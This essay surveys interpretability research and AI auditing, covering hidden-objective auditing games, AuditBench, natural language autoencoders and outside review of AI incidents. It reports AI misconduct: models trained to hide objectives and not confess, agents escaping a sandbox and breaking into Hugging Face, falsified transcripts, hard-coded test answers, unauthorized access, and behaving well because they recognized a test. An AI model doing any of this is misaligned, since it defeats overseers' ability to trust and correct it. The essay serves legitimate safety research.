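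One reason for the change was disappointment with SAEs. During the first half of 2024, the team improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but learned little about whether SAEs would be useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error would allow a researcher to do. Usefulness was easier to judge on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

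Models had also begun to do things that matter for safety, such as recognizing when they were being tested. Researchers had learned to train a chosen fault into a model, which gave experiments a known right answer. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

Under the team's rule of "method minimalism", researchers first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and linear probes. They design something new only after these fail, so every project starts with a baseline. The wider field, by contrast, had already put a great deal of work into SAEs when AxBench compared them with prompting.

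Researchers on the team may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would test what they have found. For example, a researcher who believes that one sentence in a prompt makes a model resist shutdown can test that understanding by removing the sentence and checking whether the model still resists.

In his talk, Nanda describes another audience, the people who would have to respond to a warning. Suppose a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code. It might be acting deliberately or be confused, and Nanda expects no proper response unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. That case has to convince people who did not do the analysis. A correct prediction of how the model behaves after a change to its prompt is better evidence than a plausible story.

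### Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had moved toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

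One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real incidents were another reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

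Lindsey describes three kinds of work, and each implies a different user and a different measure of success.

| Work | Likely user | Fitting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misbehavior that a model does not put into words | Staff who watch training and deployment | Cases caught that a reader of the text would miss, and the number of false alarms |
| Finding the root cause of a behavior | Engineers who can change the training | Whether removing the cause stops the behavior |
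| Explaining incidents legibly to the public | Customers, journalists and officials | Whether readers understand the account correctly and can check it |

The last row differs most from the field's earlier work. A researcher who doubts a feature's label can look at the texts that activate it, but a journalist usually has only the company's summary. Clear writing helps the journalist understand that summary but not check whether it is true.

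*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published ten days before the update, shows how the measures had changed. It tested whether a model's individual neurons were useful for safety work without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. An engineer could use these results to choose a detector, but could not choose one from a figure for reconstruction error.

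### An audit with a known answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested interpretability tools on an auditor's task before either team announced its change. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later reused this model and described its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. For the game, the researchers invented a scientific paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models shared. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice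 to see a doctor.

The model first learned about this paper from documents in its training data. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had therefore found only a symptom of the root cause, which was that the model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers could check this with the five biases left out of the further training, because a model that had merely picked up 47 habits would not show the other five.

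Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

As a user study, the game was better than most in explainable AI. Participants did the job the tools were meant for, and their success did not depend on whether they liked the explanations. But only four teams took part, so the one failure could be due to that team's skill or luck as well as its access. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Because the game included no harmless model, it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

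Later work suggests that the SAE's own training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents audited the same model with SAEs. The agents succeeded when that data included the documents about the invented paper and failed when it did not. The SAE may have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, and an auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know which documents to include.

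### AI agents as the auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the tools to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps. They trained each copy of a model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations. They trained some copies on sample conversations showing the behavior and others on documents describing it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

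The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A second language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 investigations in total, far more than human teams could do.

Every set of tools included ordinary chat. Three of the techniques change how the agent prompts the model:

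- *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Marks and colleagues introduced this technique.
- *Prefilling* makes the model start its answer with words the agent has chosen.

In some versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the technique and gave the agent all the results.

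| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with the helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with the helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the three best techniques, none of which needs access to that activity. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. SAEs helped a lot with one model, which was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in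 8 with an SAE, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. But prefilling with the helper succeeded in 15.

The study's most important finding for tool builders is a "tool-to-agent gap". A tool can produce accurate evidence of a hidden behavior when researchers test the tool by itself, but still fail to help the agent find that behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three explanations.

First, the agent often doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the investigations that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it.

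Second, a tool can distract the agent from work it would otherwise have done well. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the reports. People who accept AI advice without checking it make a similar mistake.

Third, the agent may see the evidence but fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

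Feature attributions had the same weakness with human readers. The helper's success also resembles Oregon State University's result, in which people given identical explanations found more flaws when they followed the after-action review procedure. In both studies, a better way of using the evidence probably helped more than better evidence alone would have.

The percentages may not carry over to real audits. The main results come from variants of one model, Llama 3.3, and from a single small investigator agent, and a more capable agent might use the tools better. Allowing ten guesses per investigation is generous, because a safety team would have to work out which one was right. Behaviors deliberately trained into a model may also leave clearer traces than ones that develop by accident. Even so, nearly every method failed on the hardest group of these artificial models, where no tool improved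 on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

An SAE gives its reader a list of features, and somebody has to work out what the list means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces sentences instead. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activity h at one layer, for one token of text.
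2. A *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of the model, receives h and writes a description of it, z.
3. A *reconstructor*, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activity, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The idea is that the reconstructor can recover the activity only if the description contains the right information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by

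fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require z to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude. They also checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

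NLAs helped engineers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

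The descriptions can also reveal suspicions that a model never writes down. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the possibility in its text. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the NLA's figure fell or stayed the same, as it should if it reflects the model's suspicion. But on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, where the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. They recommend using the figure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

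### The old auditing game, replayed by agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents auditing the model from the 2025 game. The agents could find the root cause with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, which matters for outside auditors because they may never see a company's training data. SAEs did not reliably help. However, the agents did not find significantly more of the individual biases with an NLA. When they could search just the first-stage training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

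The test was also easier than a real audit in at least one way. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had no reason to choose the middle layer over the later one.

The researchers who built the tool also decided how to measure its success. One Anthropic model wrote the descriptions, a second used them to investigate, and a third graded the reports. The researchers added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier grading undervalued it. They calibrated the grader on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. The added rule is defensible, but it favors the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

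### Fluent descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. The description of one passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstruction score rose, so a better score does not mean a more truthful description.

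Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't show whether a particular claim is true.

The researchers could count these errors because they had the original text for comparison. They have no such record of what the model was thinking, and rules of thumb that work for claims about the text may fail for claims about the model's thinking. In the blackmail test, one description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That sentence is another network's guess at what a list of numbers means, though it sounds like a confession. Bansal's experiments, in which well-written arguments for wrong answers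 made people less accurate, suggest that human auditors may believe such sentences too readily.

Some descriptions of a model's internal activity reflect something that affects its behavior. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

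Another case shows how a description could mislead the public. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and had it use a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A news report that quoted only the word "deception" would have suggested that the model had planned to deceive.

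### What outside auditors could check

Anthropic's researchers could test the Russian-language explanation because they had the training data. Outside auditors usually have much less to work with. In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's latest risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

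Investigators of an incident at OpenAI had more evidence but still depended on what the models had written. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the official reports, Henry (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. According to Henry, the word "interpretability" does not appear in METR's 91 pages.

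How much an outsider can verify depends on the access the company gives.

| The auditor has | The auditor can check | The auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company's report | Whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents | That the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Transcripts | Whether the company's account matches what the model wrote | That nobody, including the model, altered them |
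| The ability to prompt the model | Whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model does when the prompt changes | That the model acts the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| The company's tools, on cases the auditor chooses | Whether the tools find a fault that someone else planted, and stay silent when there is none | That the tools work as well on faults nobody planted |
| Weights and training data | Any of the above, with independent tools | That the company handed over the right model and all the data |

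The third row offers more than it may seem to. The best techniques in AuditBench required only prompting, although a company would have to allow raw text completion and prefilling, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. With access to the company's tools, an auditor could also repeat Adebayo's sanity check by asking for descriptions of a model with random weights. If these were as fluent and specific as the descriptions of the real model, fluency would not be evidence of accuracy. Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can already measure how often the method is wrong on those models, though the rate for Claude may differ.

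Regulators could in principle inspect a company's models even if the company objects that they are trade secrets. A rule like the one in the Austrian credit case, which requires a company to show its secrets to the authority or court, would let officials run the tools themselves without making the weights public. Regulators would also need staff who can use the tools, since AuditBench suggests that access to a tool does not guarantee any benefit from it.

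Bordt and colleagues argued that an examiner who can run a model should test its decisions directly and doesn't need explanations. This is convincing for a lender's model, which can't detect that it is being tested, but less so for a model like Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well because it recognized the test. In that case, an auditor could learn something from the model's internal activity that more testing would not reveal. Any examination requires access to the model, so the most basic requirement after an incident is that the company preserve it and let investigators run it.

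## Proposals for organizing mechanistic interpretability research

An investigator who can run the model behind an incident still needs a method for answering the question the incident raises, and whether one exists depends on what interpretability researchers have chosen to work on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defended four main ways of choosing: judging work by the actions it allows, settling definitions before inventing methods, starting from a proxy task, and continuing to try to understand models completely.

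### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by its *actionability*. They call a finding about a model actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action, and *validation* is how well they have shown that it helps. A remark that some finding could inform safety research is at the bottom of both scales. A robotics project they cite as a success rates much higher on both. Its researchers estimated which training demonstrations had harmed the robot's performance, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

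The second scale is essential because changing a decision can make it worse. In Bansal's experiments, explanations changed people's judgments of beer reviews partly by leading them to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The ratings also depend on who gives them. Orgad and colleagues rate the chess study highly even though it had no control group.

They ask authors to name their audience and the decision they hope to support, because each audience needs a different output. A developer needs to know which training examples or parts of the model to change. A doctor needs reasons stated in medical terms, and an end user needs a short rationale and a way to steer the model. They suggest giving policymakers and auditors summaries of the whole system. Summaries suit busy officials but are the hardest of these outputs to check.

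Orgad and colleagues would compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other, to avoid what they call "grading on a curve". They would also expect a good intervention to leave the model's other abilities intact and to work on more than one model. They would ask whether a method aimed at governance gives officials a less disruptive option than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment.

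The main worry about these proposals is that they would leave too little support for exploratory work. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to DeepMind's pragmatic proposal by comparing the field's present transformation to that of Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples of useful exploratory work. For instance, the attention heads that continue ABABA with B later helped researchers design better *state space models*, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every word. However, his examples are all successes, so they can't show how often exploratory work succeeds.

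Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to keep track of actionability, not to demand it from every paper. Reviewers may demand it anyway, and authors could easily satisfy them just by describing a use, since 76% of the explainability papers in Moshkovitz's count already demonstrated or discussed a concrete one. Asking for validation whenever authors claim a use would put less pressure on exploratory work and more on papers that make unsupported claims.

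### Definitions before new methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that researchers have been working in the wrong order, inventing a method first and only later asking what it should explain, to whom, and how to tell whether it worked. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one of their examples, because whoever trains one has to choose how sparse to make it, but nobody has specified what greater sparsity means for the person reading the explanation.

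They recommend that every paper on an explanation method do five things:

1. Define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom.
2. Make claims that some experiment could refute.
3. Test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated aim.
4. Describe a concrete use in the real world.
5. Test the method in that use, with the people it is for.

They also want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in itself. This would remove one incentive to keep inventing methods.

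Their example of a good definition is that of the counterfactual explanation, the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the model's output. But this definition leaves open how to measure "smallest", and the refused loan applicant got a different answer from each measure. A definition is valuable because it makes a method easier to criticize, but researchers still have to test the method.

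To make testing less work, they also recommend that researchers check whether an automatic score predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, researchers could give auditors several SAEs and see whether the ones with higher auto-interpretability scores help them find more hidden behaviors. If so, researchers could rely on the score from day to day and repeat the audits occasionally. If not, they could stop trying to improve the score.

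Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish explainable AI from deep learning, which also developed its methods long before its theory. They argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate, and that explainable AI has no such signal. SAEs had metrics that improved, such as reconstruction error, but nobody had linked those metrics to a use.

Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as useful to someone. They largely exempt research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding, which includes much of mechanistic interpretability as long as researchers don't promise more. A paper describing how a model represents lying would be exempt unless it presented the features it found as a lie detector. Researchers could avoid the checklist by promising less, but that would still help readers, who would know that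 nobody had tested the features as a detector.

### Proxy tasks that drift from their goal

Google DeepMind's team adopted the pragmatic position in 2025, under which researchers choose a measurable task first so that they can measure their progress. A team may then get better at the task without getting closer to its goal. Explainable AI researchers have already had this problem with tests in which people predict an AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues could expose it because they also measured the decisions people made with the AI's help. Nobody can yet make such a comparison for a task that stands in for the safety of future models.

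Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to look for flaws in their own proxy tasks and to change a task that no longer tracks the goal. Because it is hard to notice when this has happened, a partial safeguard is to keep several different tasks and optimize for only one of them. Suppose a team builds a lie detector using lies that a model was told to tell, and also tests it on lies the model picked up in training and on cases where the model hid something without stating a falsehood. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on the first task but stays at 60% on the other two, the team has improved at detecting instructed lies but has learned little about deception in general.

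### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He reports that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, and argues that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* also expresses confidence that researchers can make the most advanced AI systems understandable, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in that being true.

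Full understanding matters most when someone wants to claim that a model does *not* contain something. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose the team had started out thinking there was a 20% chance that such a circuit existed. If the circuit could equally well be anywhere, and the team would have recognized it, the chance that it exists is now

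(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

The search has barely changed the probability that there is a hidden fault. Examining 95% of the computations would have lowered it to about 1%. A pragmatic researcher can fix the faults they find, but no number of successful fixes shows that no other faults remain.

Researchers may not be able to tell when their understanding of a network is complete. Barez and colleagues describe three analyses of networks trained on group operations, a narrow mathematical task. A 2023 paper proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included both. A language model does far more than these networks, and analyzing one in the same detail can be impractical.

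According to Barez and colleagues, Gao's response is to start with loose tests and tighten them as methods improve. One test is whether a feature's description lets someone predict when the feature will be active. Another is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Researchers can then measure progress on ambitious work before it reaches its goal. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model this year can't wait for the strictest test, and Barez and colleagues warn that holding back useful systems until researchers understand them completely also has drawbacks.

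### When the baseline wins

The four positions disagree on whether researchers should abandon a method that loses to something simpler, as SAEs did in AxBench, where prompting steered models far better. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it is "not always imperative" to beat baselines that offer no insight into the model. There is a good case for this leniency with a young method. An engineer choosing a tool needs to know what works best today, but a researcher may want to know whether a feature does what its label suggests, which can be true even if a prompt changes the same behavior more easily.

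But if leniency had no limit, no result could ever count against a method. Researchers could set a limit by stating in advance what their method should eventually do better than the baseline, then reporting the gap each time they test it. SAEs have a mixed record by this standard. Better labels narrowed the gap in steering, but the advantage that Smith and colleagues had expected on unfamiliar harmful requests did not appear. The second result is more damaging because that advantage was supposed to justify the effort of using SAEs.

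Orgad and colleagues concede that developers outside the field, whose priority is building better models, will want decisive evidence that interpretability works better than the alternatives and takes little extra effort. They also concede that this evidence does not yet exist for many lines of research.

### Six orientations and their combinations

The four proposals mostly concern different decisions, so they are easier to reconcile than their advocates' disagreements suggest. Proxy tasks and the goal of full understanding are reasons for choosing a project, definitions determine how to state it, and actionability is a standard for judging the result. Barez and colleagues divide the field more finely, into six orientations.

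| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety problems now | Performance on proxy tasks | Short term |
| Ambitious | Explain all of a model's computation | Faithful explanations that allow predictions | Long term |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Measurable changes that coincide with new mechanisms | Long term |
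| Across time | Predict and shape what training will produce | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium term |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | Medium term |
| Automated | Let machines do the analysis at scale | Coverage, faithfulness and robustness | Short term |

They also rate each orientation for how well it scales and how well it would withstand a deceptive model. They rate ambitious research low on scalability and high on resistance to deception. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, much like the positions on DARPA's chart of accuracy and explainability.

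A single project can draw on several orientations. Suppose a chatbot refuses harmless questions about medicines. Researchers could ask the model why and treat its answer as a hypothesis, since models often give plausible but false accounts of themselves. They could then use an automated search to look for features that match the answer, switch those features off to test whether they cause the refusals, and examine copies of the model saved during training to find out when the features appeared. They would then change the training data and count how many harmless questions the model still refuses. They would also need to check whether rewriting the chatbot's instructions worked just as well.

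Some researchers combine the pragmatic and ambitious positions by building models that are easier to understand from the start, for example with sparse connections. This resembles Rudin's advice to prefer interpretable models, but it is unclear whether such designs can lead to complete understanding of a language model. Proponents of the two positions still compete for researchers and money. Barez and colleagues call the division of resources an open, nontechnical problem. They recommend that anyone planning a large investment in interpretability first estimate how much more it would improve safety than the same money spent elsewhere.

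### How far the comparison with explainable AI holds

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize saliency maps and SAEs in nearly the same terms, and the two have similar histories. Researchers developed both before agreeing on what they were for, then improved their scores on metrics that nobody had connected to a use. Tests with random weights later showed that both could produce convincing output that depended little on what the model had learned. However, mechanistic interpretability differs from most earlier explainable AI in three ways that could help it avoid the same outcome.

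The first is that researchers can intervene inside the model. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a language model that sorts a list. If researchers have correctly identified the part that compares items, they should be able to change it so that two particular items swap places and the rest of the list stays the same. A heatmap doesn't give researchers a prediction that specific. LIME and RISE also ran experiments, but on the model's input, so the difference is one of degree. The results of interventions can also fit several explanations, as the group operations papers showed, and they test only whether an explanation fits the model, not whether it would help a doctor or an auditor make better decisions.

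The second difference is that many users work in the same laboratory as the researchers. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could trace a model's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. DARPA's teams seldom had that kind of contact with intelligence analysts. Working in the same laboratory speeds up feedback and should make it harder to mistake a useless tool for a useful one. However, the people who build a tool, use it and declare it a success may all work for one company, so outsiders have little reason to accept their verdict as independent.

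Finally, the readers are often experts or machines. An expert who doubts a result can rerun the analysis. AI agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, which removes much of the excuse that user studies are slow and expensive. But Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic tools such as *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, have so far brought interpretability agents no clear gains. A tool that did help an agent might still confuse a person. Researchers also have plans for readers who are neither experts nor machines. Barez's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) introduces its vision with a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. The experiments on doctors and other decision-makers apply fully to that reader.

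### One request, specified for three people

The research task "find features related to deception" is ambiguous. Such a feature could be active when the model processes text about a con artist, when it detects that a user is lying, or when it is about to mislead someone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes features that recognize deception from mechanisms that cause it. Which of these matters, and what would count as finding it, depends on the intended audience.

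| | Researcher | Incident investigator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this feature cause the model to say things it represents as false? | Did the model represent its report as false when it wrote it? | Is the company's claim that its model doesn't deceive customers justified? |
| Output | A feature, with a prediction of what changing it will do | An account of one incident, including rival explanations | A statement of what examiners searched, what they found and how often their method is wrong |
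| Baseline | Difference in means, and random changes of the same size | The transcript, and reruns with altered prompts | Tests of the model's behavior |
| Test | New situations that played no part in finding the feature | Staged incidents, some deliberate and some honest mistakes | Models with and without planted deception, chosen by an outsider |

Suppose a researcher tests a feature in a model that gives false answers in 40 of 100 new situations. Switching the feature off reduces this to 12, subtracting a difference in means reduces it to 8, and a random change of the same size leaves it at 39. The feature evidently contributes to the false answers, which is useful to the researcher, but an engineer who only wants fewer false answers should use the difference in means. The researcher should also check that the model can still answer ordinary questions and summarize a detective story, since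 a damaged model might give fewer false answers just because it answers less often.

**The incident investigator.** Suppose an AI agent reports that it has run a set of software tests when it has not. The company would respond differently to a deliberate lie than to a confused model. An active "deception" feature doesn't settle which it was, because the model may only have noticed a discrepancy, as Opus 4.6 apparently did with its rigged calculator. To test whether the feature helps, researchers could stage 20 incidents, half of them deliberate lies. Investigators might classify 12 correctly from transcripts alone and 15 when also shown the feature's activity. But if all five remaining errors are honest mistakes classified as lies, the feature may have made investigators too ready to accuse. The study should therefore report false accusations and missed lies separately.

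For regulators, Barez and colleagues recommend that a company reporting no deception circuit state exactly where it looked, for instance among the parts of the model with the top 10% of attribution scores. The claim is even weaker if the company searched an SAE's reconstruction, because the SAE may not compute things the same way the model does. They also advise regulators to separate the guesses of automated tools from findings that people or causal tests have confirmed, and to repeat the analysis whenever the company retrains the model.

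The regulator needs error rates as well as a list of features. Suppose 5 of 100 models on the market deceive customers, and a method flags 4 of them along with 10 of the 95 honest ones. Of the 14 flagged models, 10 would be honest, so a flag would justify closer inspection but not a ban.
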